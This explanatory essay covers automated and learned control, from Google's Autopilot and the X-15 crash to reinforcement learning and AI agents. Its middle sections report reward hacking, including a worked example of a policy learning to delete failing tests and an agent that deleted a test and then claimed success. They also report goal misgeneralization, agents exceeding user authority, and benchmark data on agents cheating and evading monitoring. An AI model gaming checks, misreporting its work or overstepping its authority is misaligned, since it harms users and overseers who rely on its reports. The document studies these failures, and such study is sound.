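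Google tests a new version of the algorithm in stages. Engineers first run it on recorded data. They then do a dry run, in which the new version works inside the live system but only logs its recommendations, as VERA did in its published test. At both stages, the engineers examine the jobs with the worst results, which have exposed programming errors and unintended effects of the algorithm. Neither stage can show how a job would react to its new limit. A killed copy may restart normally or fail again, and delayed customers may leave or send their requests twice. The new version therefore sets real limits for a small fraction of users in one cluster, a group of roughly 10,000 machines. If that goes well, Google extends it to other clusters one at a time, several hours apart, and can reverse the change if something looks wrong.

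Owners have a dashboard that charts their job's memory use alongside the limits Autopilot has computed. The dashboard shows these limits even for jobs that still have manual ones, so an owner can compare the two for weeks before handing over control. Google eventually made Autopilot the default for small jobs, with advance notice and the option to refuse, and met almost no resistance.

### An aircraft that tuned its own controls

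A typical Google service can lose a copy of its program without much harm. The X-15, an American rocket plane that flew 199 times between 1959 and 1968, had only one pilot and one set of control surfaces. It flew at more than six times the speed of sound and as high as 108 kilometres, where there is almost no air for those surfaces to push against.

When the pilot moved the stick, the plane's electronics calculated how fast the plane should turn. Gyroscopes measured how fast it was turning, and the controller moved the tail surfaces in proportion to the difference. Engineers call the size of this response the gain. Too little gain makes the plane sluggish, and too much makes it oscillate because each correction overshoots in the opposite direction from the last. The right gain depends on the air, so a setting that barely moves the plane at high altitude can shake it violently lower down.

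Two of the three X-15s had fixed gains that the pilot could select. The third, the X-15-3, had Honeywell's MH-96, which adjusted its own. Instead of measuring the air, the MH-96 checked its own output for the small, rapid oscillations that appear when a control loop is close to instability. In simplified form, its gain changer computed

error = size of the oscillation − permitted size

and lowered the gain when the error was positive and raised it when the error was negative. This kept the gain about as high as the plane could stand, and the designers did not need to know its aerodynamics precisely in advance.

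The system worked well for most of its 65 flights. Pilots rated the X-15-3 about as highly as the other two planes in most phases of flight and preferred it for leaving and re-entering the atmosphere. But the system compensated for so much that it removed cues they were used to. For example, lowering the landing gear normally tilts a plane slightly, which confirms that the gear has moved, but the controller cancelled the tilt. NASA found that the pilots generally liked this but were somewhat uncomfortable with it. They usually did not notice when electronic parts failed in flight, partly because the gain adjusted to make up for the loss.

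The pilot's commands could also conflict with the controller's. On a 1962 X-15 flight, Neil Armstrong tried to push the nose down while an automatic mode was holding it at a set angle to the airflow, and the plane went far off its planned course (Lorenzo, Grandhi and Takahashi, 2025, *Investigation of Stability and Control Shortcomings of the North American X-15*).

The gain changer's more basic weakness was that it relied on the oscillation, an indirect and sometimes misleading sign of whether the gain was too high. Turbulence, electrical noise or the pilot's own movements could resemble an oscillation and drive the gain down. On one flight, noise reduced the gain so far that the pilot gave up on the automatic system and fired the small steering rockets by hand. A large or rapid command could instead overload the electronics and mask a real oscillation, so the gain kept rising. The control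 surfaces then swung back and forth as fast as their machinery allowed, and the swinging sustained itself. Because the same surfaces controlled pitch (nose up or down) and roll, a violent pitch correction could leave them no movement for roll.

### The crash of November 1967

*The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, by Barshi, Statler and Orr, reconstructs Major Michael Adams's X-15-3 flight of November 15, 1967, second by second. One minute after launch, a motor in an experiment on the right wingtip began to arc and disturbed the plane's electrical system for almost three minutes. Managers had not required anyone to test the equipment under flight conditions. Warning lights showed Adams that his flight computer and instruments were malfunctioning, and he reported this to the ground. While rocking the wings for another experiment, he banked further than planned, and the nose began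 to drift to the right.

Adams later switched to firing the steering rockets by hand. The main instrument on his panel had two modes, and the evidence suggests he responded to the less common one as if it were the usual one. Ground controllers had seen signs of trouble in their data, but they told him he was in "real good shape" 36 seconds before he reported a spin.

Adams recovered from the spin after three turns, upside down and diving at 45 degrees. Seven seconds later the MH-96 began to oscillate and drove the control surfaces to their limits at full speed. The plane started to break up 17 seconds after that, and he was killed.

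Barshi and colleagues conclude that the arcing set off the accident and that the oscillation destroyed the aircraft. They also think Adams would very likely have survived if ground staff had called off the mission at the first clear signs of malfunction. Switching off the MH-96 would probably have prevented the oscillation. Adams was supposed to do that when he took manual control, but he was overloaded and apparently forgot. The MH-96 thus took away what may have been his last chance to recover. Its tendency to oscillate near maximum gain was already known. When Dennehy, Orr and colleagues reviewed the case for NASA in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (2014), it was still the only fatal accident of an aircraft or spacecraft with an adaptive flight controller.

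### Simulating the flight with a modern controller

Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky simulated the flight in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program* (2008), using a model of the plane and a reconstruction of the MH-96. They represented the electrical disturbance as a sudden 80% loss of effectiveness in the right-hand surface that controlled pitch and roll. The simulated plane drifted about 15 degrees off its heading, left its planned path near the top of the climb and fell into a spin, while the gain oscillated much as it had in the real flight.

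They then replaced the MH-96 with a modern adaptive controller, and the plane recovered and completed the flight. The new controller starts from gains calculated beforehand for many combinations of speed and altitude. It then adjusts its response to make the plane move more like a model with no faults. When a control surface reaches the end of its travel, the controller calculates how much of the remaining error comes from that limit and adapts only to the rest. Otherwise it would keep commanding the surface to move past its limit.

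Dydek and colleagues go well beyond their evidence when they conclude that all of the roughly 200 X-15 flights would have been safe with such a controller. Their simulation assumes the 80% loss and leaves out the faulty instruments. It replaces the pilot with a formula that steers toward the planned path, which excludes errors in reading the instruments. It did not reproduce the excessive wing-rocking or Adams's recovery from the spin. The new controller also allows for limits on how far the surfaces can move, whereas NASA's explanation of the oscillation depends largely on how fast they could move. The simulation does show that a controller designed to account for its own limits can handle one fault that the MH-96 could not.

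*Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited* (Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, 2010), a later version of the study, describes how researchers first wanted adaptive controllers to outperform fixed ones, but came to concentrate on designs that stay stable after hard experience with the trade-off between performance and stability.

### Changes that can be reversed

Restoring the previous gain would not have put Adams back at a safe altitude. On the ground, engineers can often undo a change before it does much harm. *Instruction Set Migration at Warehouse Scale* (2025) describes how Google used automated tools to prepare its programs for Arm processors, which have a different design from the processors most of the programs had been running on. The tools changed each program's release settings and tested the result. In one release system, the share of programs approved for Arm rose from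 4.8% to 59.6%. Google rolled back 1.8% of the programs in early testing, 1% after engineers fixed some bugs, and less than 0.8% in the final phase.

Unlike Autopilot, these tools do not keep adjusting the same setting, but they became more autonomous over time. The people responsible for the programs initially had to approve each change, and the share they refused fell from about 5% to 0.6%. In the final phase, a general approval for all changes replaced individual approvals. The low rollback rate makes the general approval easier to defend, although it counts only failures that a test or a person detected.

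Some systems look for such failures automatically. *Blink Twice* (Breese, Prabhakaran and colleagues, 2025) presents one for Apache Spark, a widely used program for processing large amounts of data, in deployments that upgrade Spark continually without involving users. The system detects when an upgrade has made a user's job worse and keeps that job on a fixed version.

When a system makes repeated changes, rollback can also stop it from swinging between opposite errors. *Pioneer Agent* (2026) describes an AI agent that keeps retraining small language models to correct their mistakes. In one benchmark test, the agent added 17 examples to fix two remaining errors. Accuracy fell from 99.3% to 98.5%, so it restored the earlier model. When retraining a spam filter, it alternated between adding spam to catch more of it and adding legitimate messages to reduce false alarms. Each correction went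 too far, much as the X-15's did when the gain was too high, and an automatic check detected this each time.

When changes are hard to undo, designers can decide in advance what the software may alter, as regulators do when they approve planned changes to medical software. Autopilot lets owners set a floor and a ceiling for the same reason. But if a program outgrows the ceiling, Autopilot cannot raise the limit further, and copies of the program start to fail until someone changes the ceiling.

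## How does a learned policy acquire rules that nobody wrote?

Google's engineers wrote the rule that Autopilot uses to set memory limits, but nobody wrote VERA's rule. It came from reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions, receives a score for the results, and changes so that high-scoring actions become more likely. People define the score and choose the training situations, and the resulting behaviour depends on what scores well in those situations.

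### Learning from a score

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained neural networks to navigate eight-by-eight mazes. The network receives the state, which is the situation at one moment, as a picture of the maze. An action is a move up, down, left or right. The reward is 1 for reaching a particular object, such as a red cross, and −0.1 for every other move.

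The return is the total reward from one attempt. A route of six moves has a return of 1 − 5 × 0.1 = 0.5, and a route of ten moves has a return of 0.1. Training therefore favours short routes, although nobody gave the network a rule about distance.

The policy gives each of the four moves a probability, based on the picture. At first these probabilities are more or less arbitrary. After each batch of attempts, an update slightly changes the network's internal numbers to make moves that led to higher returns more likely. Brown and Young trained the network this way for 3 million moves, with a new maze for every attempt, so it could not succeed by memorising one route.

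### A reward with a small flaw

The arithmetic of an update is easiest to follow with only two actions. Suppose an automatic test of some code fails, and a program can either repair the code (action A) or delete the test (action B). The designers award 1 point if every remaining test passes and subtract 0.01 for each minute taken. A repair takes 12 minutes and earns 0.88, while deletion takes 2 minutes and earns 0.98.

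The policy has a single adjustable number, θ, and chooses A with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ))

When θ is 0, p is one-half. Raising θ makes A more likely, and lowering it makes B more likely. If *r*A and *r*B are the rewards for the two actions, the average reward over many tries is

expected reward = p × *r*A + (1 − p) × *r*B

As θ rises, p rises at the rate p(1 − p), and any probability that moves from B to A changes the expected reward in proportion to *r*A − *r*B. The expected reward therefore changes with θ at the rate

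p(1 − p)(*r*A − *r*B)

At p = 0.5 this is 0.25 × (0.88 − 0.98) = −0.025, so raising θ would reduce the expected reward. The update therefore lowers θ, and the program deletes tests more often.

The program can do this without knowing either reward in advance. Each time it tries A, it raises θ by the reward times (1 − p). Each time it tries B, it lowers θ by the reward times p. Because it tries A with probability p, the average change is

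p × *r*A(1 − p) − (1 − p) × *r*B × p = p(1 − p)(*r*A − *r*B)

which is the same rate as before.

If every update changes θ by this average amount, the probability of a repair falls from 50% to 10% after about 130 updates, and to 1% after about 1,080. Even a policy that starts by repairing the code 90% of the time falls to 10% after about 266. If deletion earned only 0.001 more than repair instead of 0.1, the policy would still shift toward deletion, but it would take a hundred times as many updates. If the designers instead subtracted a point from the original reward for deleting a test, deletion would earn −0.02, and a policy starting at 50% would reach 90% repairs in about 15 updates.

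Nobody wrote a rule to delete failing tests. The designers wrote sensible terms for passing tests and for speed, but no term against deleting tests, because deletion had not occurred to them. They might not notice the omission early in training, because a policy that almost always repairs the code changes very slowly at first. The factor p(1 − p) is about 250 times smaller at p = 0.999 than at p = 0.5.

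Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, calls this kind of behaviour reward hacking, which means satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent. Language models are vulnerable to it because part of their training rewards answers that people or other models rate highly. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) warns that such feedback may reward the appearance of correctness. Scoring each step as well as the final answer can help when someone can check the steps, as in mathematics. But the same paper notes that this evidence does not show step-by-step scoring would catch an agent pursuing the wrong objective over a long task.

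### A correct reward and the wrong goal

A policy can also learn an unwanted rule when the reward omits nothing. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) showed this with a simple video game called CoinRun. A character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. The only reward is 10 points for reaching the coin, which is exactly what the designers want. In training, however, the coin was always at the far right.

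The researchers then put the coin in random places. The character generally ignored it and continued to the end of the level, still avoiding enemies and obstacles. Going right and going to the coin had earned the same reward throughout training, so no update could favour one over the other. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) calls this goal-environment ambiguity. The network learned the easier rule, which was apparently to go right.

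Langosco and colleagues use the score to distinguish goal misgeneralization from a flawed reward. A program that deletes tests still scores well on the reward it was trained on, whereas a CoinRun character that runs past the coin earns nothing. Designers can fix the first program by penalising deletion, but rewording the CoinRun reward would not help as long as every training level has its coin on the right.

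"Go right" was still a guess at the rule, since "go to the end wall" would have produced the same behaviour. The researchers tested this by making the wall permeable, and the character went straight through it all 114 times it got there. The part of the system that estimates future reward had learned a different substitute for the coin. Its estimates were highest just in front of the wall, whether or not a coin was visible.

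In a related experiment, the network learned to reach a yellow line in a maze and then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It went to the gem 89% of the time. In another, a network earned rewards only for opening chests, and its training mazes had twice as many chests as keys. In mazes with more keys than chests, it took detours to collect keys it could never use.

### What later work found

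Success rates can make this kind of failure look like partial success. *CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) reports a repeat of the experiment in which a normally trained character got the coin in 59.13% of levels with random coin positions. A program that moved right without looking at anything got it in 55.50%. The researchers think the small difference may come from the trained character avoiding monsters and obstacles.

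Their own proprietary method used unrewarded footage from the new levels to produce two candidate goals. A person then picked the right one by comparing two pictures. After further training on that goal, the character got the coin in 71.70% of levels. This small amount of human input evidently helped, although the character had also practiced in the new kind of level, and the normally trained one had not.

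The more obvious remedy is to vary the training levels. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of them greatly improved the results. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that spreading coins over the rightmost fifth of each level was enough for the character to find them anywhere. Sometimes more variation is needed. When Langosco and colleagues trained a network to find cheese near the corner of a maze, it kept using the corner as a guide until the cheese could appear over quite a large area.

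*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) explains why a few varied levels may not be enough. Suppose a perfect score in any level is 1, and the cheese is away from the corner in one level in a thousand. A policy that always takes the best route to the corner loses at most 0.001 on average. Training never finds the perfect policy, so if it stops within 0.001 of the best possible average, it may stop at this one. In the paper's three test games, ordinary training produced the wrong goal until levels that distinguished the two goals made up about 10% of the total in two games and about 1% in the third.

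One proposed method chooses training levels by regret, the gap between the best possible return and the return the policy actually gets. A policy that ignores the cheese has high regret on levels where the cheese is away from the corner, so training concentrates on those levels. In that game, every version of the method worked when only 1% of the original levels separated the goals. But the software must first find or create such levels. It also needs a good estimate of the best possible return. In the game with keys and chests, one version estimated this badly and did worse than ordinary training. The method also assumes that the reward is correct in these rare levels, so it doesn't protect against a flawed reward.

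Brown and Young tested whether researchers could predict a network's unintended goal from its training. They trained 108 networks to find objects of various shapes and colours, some with one goal and some with two in succession, then placed each network in mazes with two objects and recorded which it reached first. The choices were surprisingly consistent, and a single score for each object predicted the more frequent choice in about 90% of held-out pairs. Shape usually mattered more than colour, the opposite of what happened with the yellow gem, so which feature matters more seems to depend on the details of the network and its images. Preferences from the first stage of training also survived the second, and reversing the order of the stages could change the result considerably.

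Brown and Young could predict much of this from a few numbers representing how strongly training had reinforced each feature. Rules that nobody wrote are therefore not necessarily random. However, they knew in advance that an object had only a shape and a colour, while designers of most deployed systems have no such short list of features.

### Cooling a data centre

Google has used learned control to cool its data centres, which takes a great deal of electricity. In 2016 Google and its AI company DeepMind reported that neural networks trained on past sensor readings had reduced the energy used for cooling by up to 40%. At that stage the software recommended settings and operators decided whether to use them.

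By 2018 the software was applying its own settings. As the companies described it that year, the system read thousands of sensors every five minutes and predicted how different combinations of actions would affect future energy use. It then chose the combination with the lowest predicted use among those that met a set of safety constraints. The designers wrote this criterion, but which combination it selected depended on predictions the system had learned to make in training.

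The system discarded actions when it had little confidence in their results. Operators defined the constraints, and the data centre's local control system checked each instruction again before carrying it out. Operators could take over at any time, and ordinary rule-based control was available as a backup. The companies said they had deliberately kept the permitted range narrow, giving up some possible savings. Savings were about 12% at first and about 30% after nine months.

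Operators also learned from the results. In winter, the system used the weather to make the cooling water colder than they normally did, which reduced total energy use. Nobody had written that rule, but people who understood the equipment could see why it worked. Cooling is an unusually favourable case for a learned policy in this respect, because energy use and temperature can both be measured and the physics is familiar.

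DeepMind and Google later tried reinforcement learning on commercial cooling systems outside Google's data centres. In 2022 they reported energy savings of about 9% and 13% in live experiments at two sites. All of these figures come from the companies themselves.

### How an AI agent chooses its next action

An AI agent's policy is a language model, and the state it receives is mostly text. A surrounding program, called a harness, runs the loop:

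1. The harness assembles the developer's standing instructions, the user's request, a description of the available tools, and a history of earlier actions and results.
2. The model calculates a probability for every possible next fragment of text, selects one, adds it, and repeats this until it has produced a complete message.
3. If the message calls for a tool, for example to open a file or send an email, the harness runs the tool and adds the result to the history.
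4. The model then produces another message from the longer text. The loop ends when the model gives a final answer or reaches a limit on time or steps.

The probabilities come from several stages of training. Developers first train the model to predict large amounts of text. They then usually train it on examples of good answers and use reinforcement learning, where the rewards may come from people's ratings or from automatic checks, such as whether a program passes its tests.

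An instruction to an agent therefore works differently from a memory limit in Kubernetes. The kernel can enforce the limit whatever the program does. The instruction "do not delete anything" is part of the model's input, and it makes deletion less likely only to the extent that the model has learned in training to follow such instructions. To make deletion impossible, someone has to remove the tool the agent would use to delete things or restrict what that tool can do.

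People also leave much unsaid when they give instructions in plain language. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a user, Emily, who asks an agent to look through her work inbox and suggest which messages she could archive or delete. The agent gives her a list, but it has already archived several conversations and deleted a few promotional emails. Although she has lost nothing important, most people would take "suggest" to mean that she wanted to decide herself.

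Emily's request also doesn't specify whether the agent may mark messages as read, open attachments or unsubscribe her from mailing lists. She could add a sentence about each, but she would have to think of them all first, and the designers had the same difficulty with the deleted test. Conventional access controls help only partly, because they determine whether the agent can delete email at all, and Emily may want it to do so tomorrow but not today.

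Asking her every time would solve this problem but create another. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of what goes wrong when people delegate work, counted 498 cases of agents acting outside the intended scope of a task and another 276 of agents taking consequential or hard-to-reverse actions without asking. It also counted 81 cases of agents asking for permission or information when they should have carried on.

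### How often agents exceed their authority

Zhang and colleagues, from Northeastern University, Carnegie Mellon University and the University of North Carolina, built a benchmark to measure this. They began with 44 documented cases in which an agent went beyond its instructions, and developed them into 286 tasks in areas such as office work, travel and finance. Each task specifies what the user asked for, what counts as finishing, and which actions would exceed the user's authority. The software allows those actions, but the agent can always finish the task without them. A simulated user answers the agent's questions.

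The researchers ran every task with four models, at two levels of reasoning effort and in three harnesses, for a total of 6,864 runs. Agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of them. The rate varied from 10.5% to 26.6% across the 24 combinations. A language model judged the results, and a person who checked 100 runs agreed with 97 of its judgments about authority.

Unauthorised actions had little to do with ability. Among runs that completed the task, 19.1% included one, almost the same as the overall rate. The rate also did not differ significantly between low reasoning effort (19.3%) and high effort (19.1%). The harness sometimes mattered. For example, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took unauthorised actions in about 14% of runs in two harnesses and 18.9% in the third.

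The researchers also compared pairs of tasks that differed in one respect. Agents overstepped in 17.6% of runs when someone had planted a malicious instruction and in 23.5% when the pressure was an ordinary part of the work. Whether the unauthorised action would cause direct harm made no significant difference overall. A safety test that counts only harmful results would therefore have missed many of these actions, including Emily's deleted promotions.

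Agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for those that did not. Forcing agents to ask may not have the same effect, since these agents chose when to ask. The simulated user also reliably refused anything out of bounds, whereas a real person who has already answered many questions may simply agree.

Zhang and colleagues write that a user who delegates five tasks can expect the agent to exceed its authority in one. Their evidence does not support that estimate for everyday use, because they built the tasks around known failures and included pressures that might cause them. The benchmark could also underestimate the problem, because it counts only the unauthorised actions listed for each task and its tasks are short. OpenAI and Google have since released newer models.

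### How often agents cheat

The AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, covering 20 models and averaging the share of runs with cheating over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that the scenarios use 11 environments, with five repetitions of each variant. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring, crossing a boundary, or reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. In one scenario, an agent that had to free space in shared file storage deleted a large file that another team was using.

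| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Small differences in this table mean little because of statistical uncertainty, which for Claude Opus 5.5 ranges from 1.2% to 7.8%. The gap between the top and bottom is far too large to be explained by that uncertainty, and it shows that frequent cheating by AI agents is avoidable. Gray Swan says it pays for its public tests itself, though it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

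A model's rate on one benchmark is a poor guide to its rate on another. Zhang and colleagues also tested Gemini 3.8 Flash. In their paired tasks, it exceeded its authority in 16.5% to 24.4% of runs, depending on the condition. GLM 5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, did so more often in every condition. The two benchmarks measure different behaviour in different situations.

The figures are different again in real use. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (2026), Selena Zhang and her team examined 8,600 programming sessions for the research organisation Transluce. They found severe cases of agents misrepresenting their success in about 2% of sessions, and severe cases of agents evading monitoring in about 2%. In one session, an agent deleted a test that it could not convert, then reported that it had converted the set.

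Telling agents not to cheat reduces cheating but does not eliminate it. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity exercises, each with three versions of the instructions. The strictest version listed forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. It reduced the rate of cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%. Eight models still passed some exercises by cheating, and four cheated more under stricter instructions than without them. The cheating also shifted from searching the web for answers to probing the systems that ran the test.

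These rates are not enough to identify which training failure produced the behaviour. If an agent deletes another team's file, its developer would need to know how the training reward would have scored the deletion. A high score would point to something missing from the reward, while a low score would suggest that training had included too few situations in which the files belonged to someone else. Both failures can also occur together. Faisal mentions research that Anthropic published in August 2026, in which models that had learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave more seriously elsewhere.

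## Why can designers not work out in advance what their own system will do?

Developers find out how often an AI agent cheats by running it many times and counting. This may seem odd, since a computer does only what its program and data determine. Two computing pioneers argued over the same puzzle in the journal *Science* in 1960.

### Wiener and Samuel

The mathematician Norbert Wiener founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) argued against the common belief that a machine can produce only what people have put into it. His main example was a program that played checkers. It weighted features of a position, such as the number of pieces and their freedom to move, and chose the move with the highest total. Now and then it stopped playing, reviewed its record of past games,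 and worked out which weights would best have separated the wins from the losses. After 10 to 20 hours it could beat its programmer.

That person was presumably Arthur Samuel of IBM. (A photograph in Burck (1964), *Will the computer outwit man?*, shows him playing against his own program in 1959.) Samuel replied in *Science* that September (excerpted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*). He wrote that a machine has no will and that, apart from the occasional malfunction, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". He argued that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's own, or "subsidiary intentions" that follow from them by the programmer's rules.

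Suppose Samuel's checkers program can win a piece with a move that leaves it four fewer moves to choose from. If a piece is worth 5 points and an available move is worth 1, this scores 5 − 4 = 1, which beats a quiet move that scores 0. If the program later lowers the value of a piece to 3, winning the piece scores 3 − 4 = −1, and the program plays the quiet move. Samuel had written the list of features and the procedure for changing the weights, so the program was following his instructions in both cases. But to know which move it would make, he needed the current weights, which depended on every game it had learned from.

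Samuel was right that the machine follows its program, but a programmer may still not know everything the program's instructions imply. Samuel's term "subsidiary intentions" covers all of these implications, including those the programmer had not thought of.

Wiener also argued that although people might eventually understand any machine they could build, this might take much longer than the machine took to act. He compared the problem to ataxia, in which a patient's muscles work but send back no information about their position, so the patient falls over. Similarly, an off switch is little use if nobody knows in time that they should press it. The argument still applies to modern systems such as Amazon's, where engineers could repair the empty DNS record by hand but first needed 50 minutes to identify DNS as the source of the trouble.

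Wiener went too far when he concluded that Samuel no longer fully controlled his checkers program. Samuel could still stop or rewrite it, and it could consider only the features he had listed. Wiener himself could explain that it played endgames badly because it used the same strategy throughout, although a nearly empty board needs a different one. Someone who knows a program's design can often predict what kind of mistake it will make without being able to predict its next move.

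In a draft commentary, Samuel (1981) still called Wiener's fears "largely unjustified". He preferred an earlier paper in which Wiener had said that the danger of machines lay in "our own stupidities and shortcomings". That describes a carelessly chosen memory limit well enough, but it fits the Linux scheduler less well, because each of the scheduler's rules was sensible. The programmers' shortcoming there was failing to foresee how the rules would combine, which is close to what Wiener was warning about.

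### What no program can decide

Even a very short program can be easy to follow but hard to predict. For example, a program could go through the even numbers from 4 upwards and stop if it finds one that is not the sum of two prime numbers. Anyone can carry out its steps on paper, but working out whether it will ever stop means settling Goldbach's conjecture, which mathematicians have been unable to do for more than 250 years.

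Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can tell, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. Suppose a checker could do this. Someone could then write a program D that reads another program's code and uses the checker to find out whether that program would stop if given its own code. D runs forever if the program would stop, and stops otherwise. Given its own code, D would therefore stop exactly when it did not stop. This is a contradiction, so the checker cannot exist.

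In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended this result to almost everything people might want to know about a program's behaviour. Rice's theorem covers any property that depends on what a program does rather than how it is written, provided that some programs have the property and others don't. No program can decide correctly in every case whether a given program has such a property.

No checker can determine, for every program, whether it will ever delete a file. Given any program P, one could write a new program that runs P with its access to files switched off and then deletes a file. The new program deletes a file if P stops and never does otherwise. A perfect checker for file deletion could therefore also determine whether any program stops, which Turing proved impossible.

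This theorem rules out a single method that works for every program, but people can still prove things about particular programs. VERA, the learned memory policy, changes a limit by at most 10% at a time and then applies a floor and a ceiling. Whatever its network produces, the next limit after 200 megabytes must be between 180 and 220, and the policy needs at least seven decisions in a row to cut a limit by half, because 0.9⁶ is more than 0.5. People can prove both bounds without understanding the network. A checker can also avoid the theorem's restriction by sometimes answering "don't know", as many bug-finding tools do.

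Rice's theorem also assumes unlimited memory. A real computer has a finite number of possible states, so in principle someone could examine them all. But a single kilobyte of memory has 2⁸¹⁹² possible states, a number with 2,467 digits, so size is usually a more serious obstacle than the theorem. The theorem doesn't explain why neural networks are harder to understand than schedulers, either. VERA's network does a fixed amount of arithmetic for each decision and always finishes, so Turing's halting problem doesn't arise for a single decision.

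### Counting the possible orders

The number of possibilities also grows quickly when processes run at the same time. Suppose two processes take *n* steps each. Each keeps its own steps in order, but either may take the next step at any moment. To describe one combined order, it is enough to choose which *n* of the 2*n* positions belong to one of the processes, so the number of orders is

(2*n* choose *n*) = (2*n*)! / (*n*! × *n*!)

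The steps of two processes running at the same time can occur in 6 different orders if each process has two steps, and in 184,756 if each has ten. Beyond that, adding one step to both processes nearly quadruples the number. Amazon had three Enactors, and the steps of three processes with ten steps each can occur in about 5.55 trillion orders. At a thousand tests a second, trying every order would take about three minutes for two ten-step processes and about 176 years for three.

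Two processes that take only two steps each can produce a fault. Suppose a counter stands at 0, and each process reads it and then writes back that number plus one. The counter should end at 2. The four steps can occur in six orders, but only two give the right result, those in which one process finishes before the other starts. In the other four, both processes read 0 and write 1, so the counter ends at 1.

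Those four orders may rarely occur, because the gap between the read and the write is so short. Ordinary tests mostly repeat the common orders, so a race condition can stay hidden for years. Engineers can use a lock to make one process wait until the other has finished, which reduces the possible orders from six to two. They can also use a model checker that has fewer orders to check because it treats two as the same if they differ only in the sequence of steps that cannot affect each other. Both methods require someone to specify correctly which steps share data.

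### What a proof takes for granted

A proof about a program assumes that everything the program runs on works. Héder (2020), in *The epistemic opacity of autonomous systems and the ethical consequences*, gives the example of a DNA machine that plays tic-tac-toe. Its strategy is perfect, but if the chemicals deteriorate, the machine may still make a move, and nothing in the strategy can show that the move is wrong.

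A self-driving car's software also controls where its own hardware goes, and may drive it somewhere that damages it. Even undamaged processors slow down when they get hot, so a car may recognise the same street scene better on a cool day. The paint could matter too. Héder imagines two cars that differ only in colour, one bright yellow and one pale grey. The grey one has more accidents because pedestrians don't notice it as easily, which a proof about the driving software would not account for.

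Héder concludes that designers cannot simply program a car with a chosen answer to a moral dilemma, such as which of two people to hit, because they cannot be sure what the car will perceive or do. This argument is convincing for exact behaviour, but engineers can often manage without exact predictions. Héder notes that some operating systems guarantee certain results within a fixed time, even if the processor's temperature affects how much the car can compute in that time.

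### Remy's network rules

A computer can also write the rules. In 2013 Keith Winstein and Hari Balakrishnan of MIT published Remy, a program that designs methods of congestion control, the rules each computer on a shared network connection uses to decide when to send its next packet of data. Sending too slowly wastes capacity, while sending too fast makes packets queue up and delays everyone.

Winstein and Balakrishnan, in *TCP ex Machina*, specified a range of networks, a pattern of traffic and an objective, which in its main version was to maximise

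score = log(throughput) − δ × log(delay)

Throughput is the amount of data delivered per second, and δ sets how much delay affects the score. If δ is 1, doubling both throughput and delay leaves the score unchanged. If δ is 0.1, doubling throughput makes up for a delay up to 1,024 times as long.

Remy then produced a table of rules. A computer using the table keeps three measurements: how far apart acknowledgements of its packets arrive, how far apart it sent those packets, and how the latest round trip compares with the fastest so far. For each combination, the table gives three numbers. Two of them change how many packets may be in transit at once, and the third sets a minimum pause between packets. Remy built the table as follows:

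1. It started with one rule that covered every situation.
2. It simulated at least 16 sample networks for 100 seconds each, with every sender using the same table, and found the rule they used most.
3. It tried about 100 changes to the numbers in that rule, kept the best, and repeated this until no change improved the score. It then went on to the next most-used rule.
4. After every four rounds of this, it split the busiest rule into eight, each covering part of the original situations, and began improving those.

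This took a few hours on large servers and produced tables of 162 to 204 rules. The researchers tested them in a separate simulator against human-designed methods. In the table below, a throughput above 1 or a delay below 1 means Remy did better on that measure.

| Remy compared with | Throughput, fixed link | Delay, fixed link | Throughput, mobile link | Delay, mobile link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
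| Cubic, the usual method in Linux | 1.7 | 0.29 | 1.2 | 0.59 |
| Vegas, which tries to keep delay low | 3.1 | 0.83 | 2.2 | 2.27 |
| Cubic with help from network equipment | 1.4 | 0.13 | 1.3 | 0.77 |

The fixed link carried 15 megabits a second between eight senders, within the range Remy had designed its rules for. The mobile link replayed speeds recorded on Verizon's network, which varied from 0 to 50 megabits, and Remy's rules did better on it than the researchers had expected. A table designed for a link of exactly 15 megabits did best at that speed, but its performance fell quickly above or below it. When another Remy method shared a link with Compound, a method designed by people, the Remy method got the larger share if both paused often but a much smaller share than Compound if they rarely paused.

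Winstein and Balakrishnan wrote of the rules that "we do not yet understand clearly why they work". They had tried to write better ones themselves and failed. After studying the rules' behaviour, they could explain some of it, such as how a new connection quickly obtained a fair share of the link. But they described working out the purpose of the individual rules as a difficult job of reverse engineering, and they knew of no way other than exhaustive testing to predict how the rules would respond to unexpected conditions.

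Anyone can read a Remy table, which involves no neural network, and say exactly what a computer will do for any three measurements. But it is hard to see why the numbers in the table are good ones, because that depends on how all the other computers respond.

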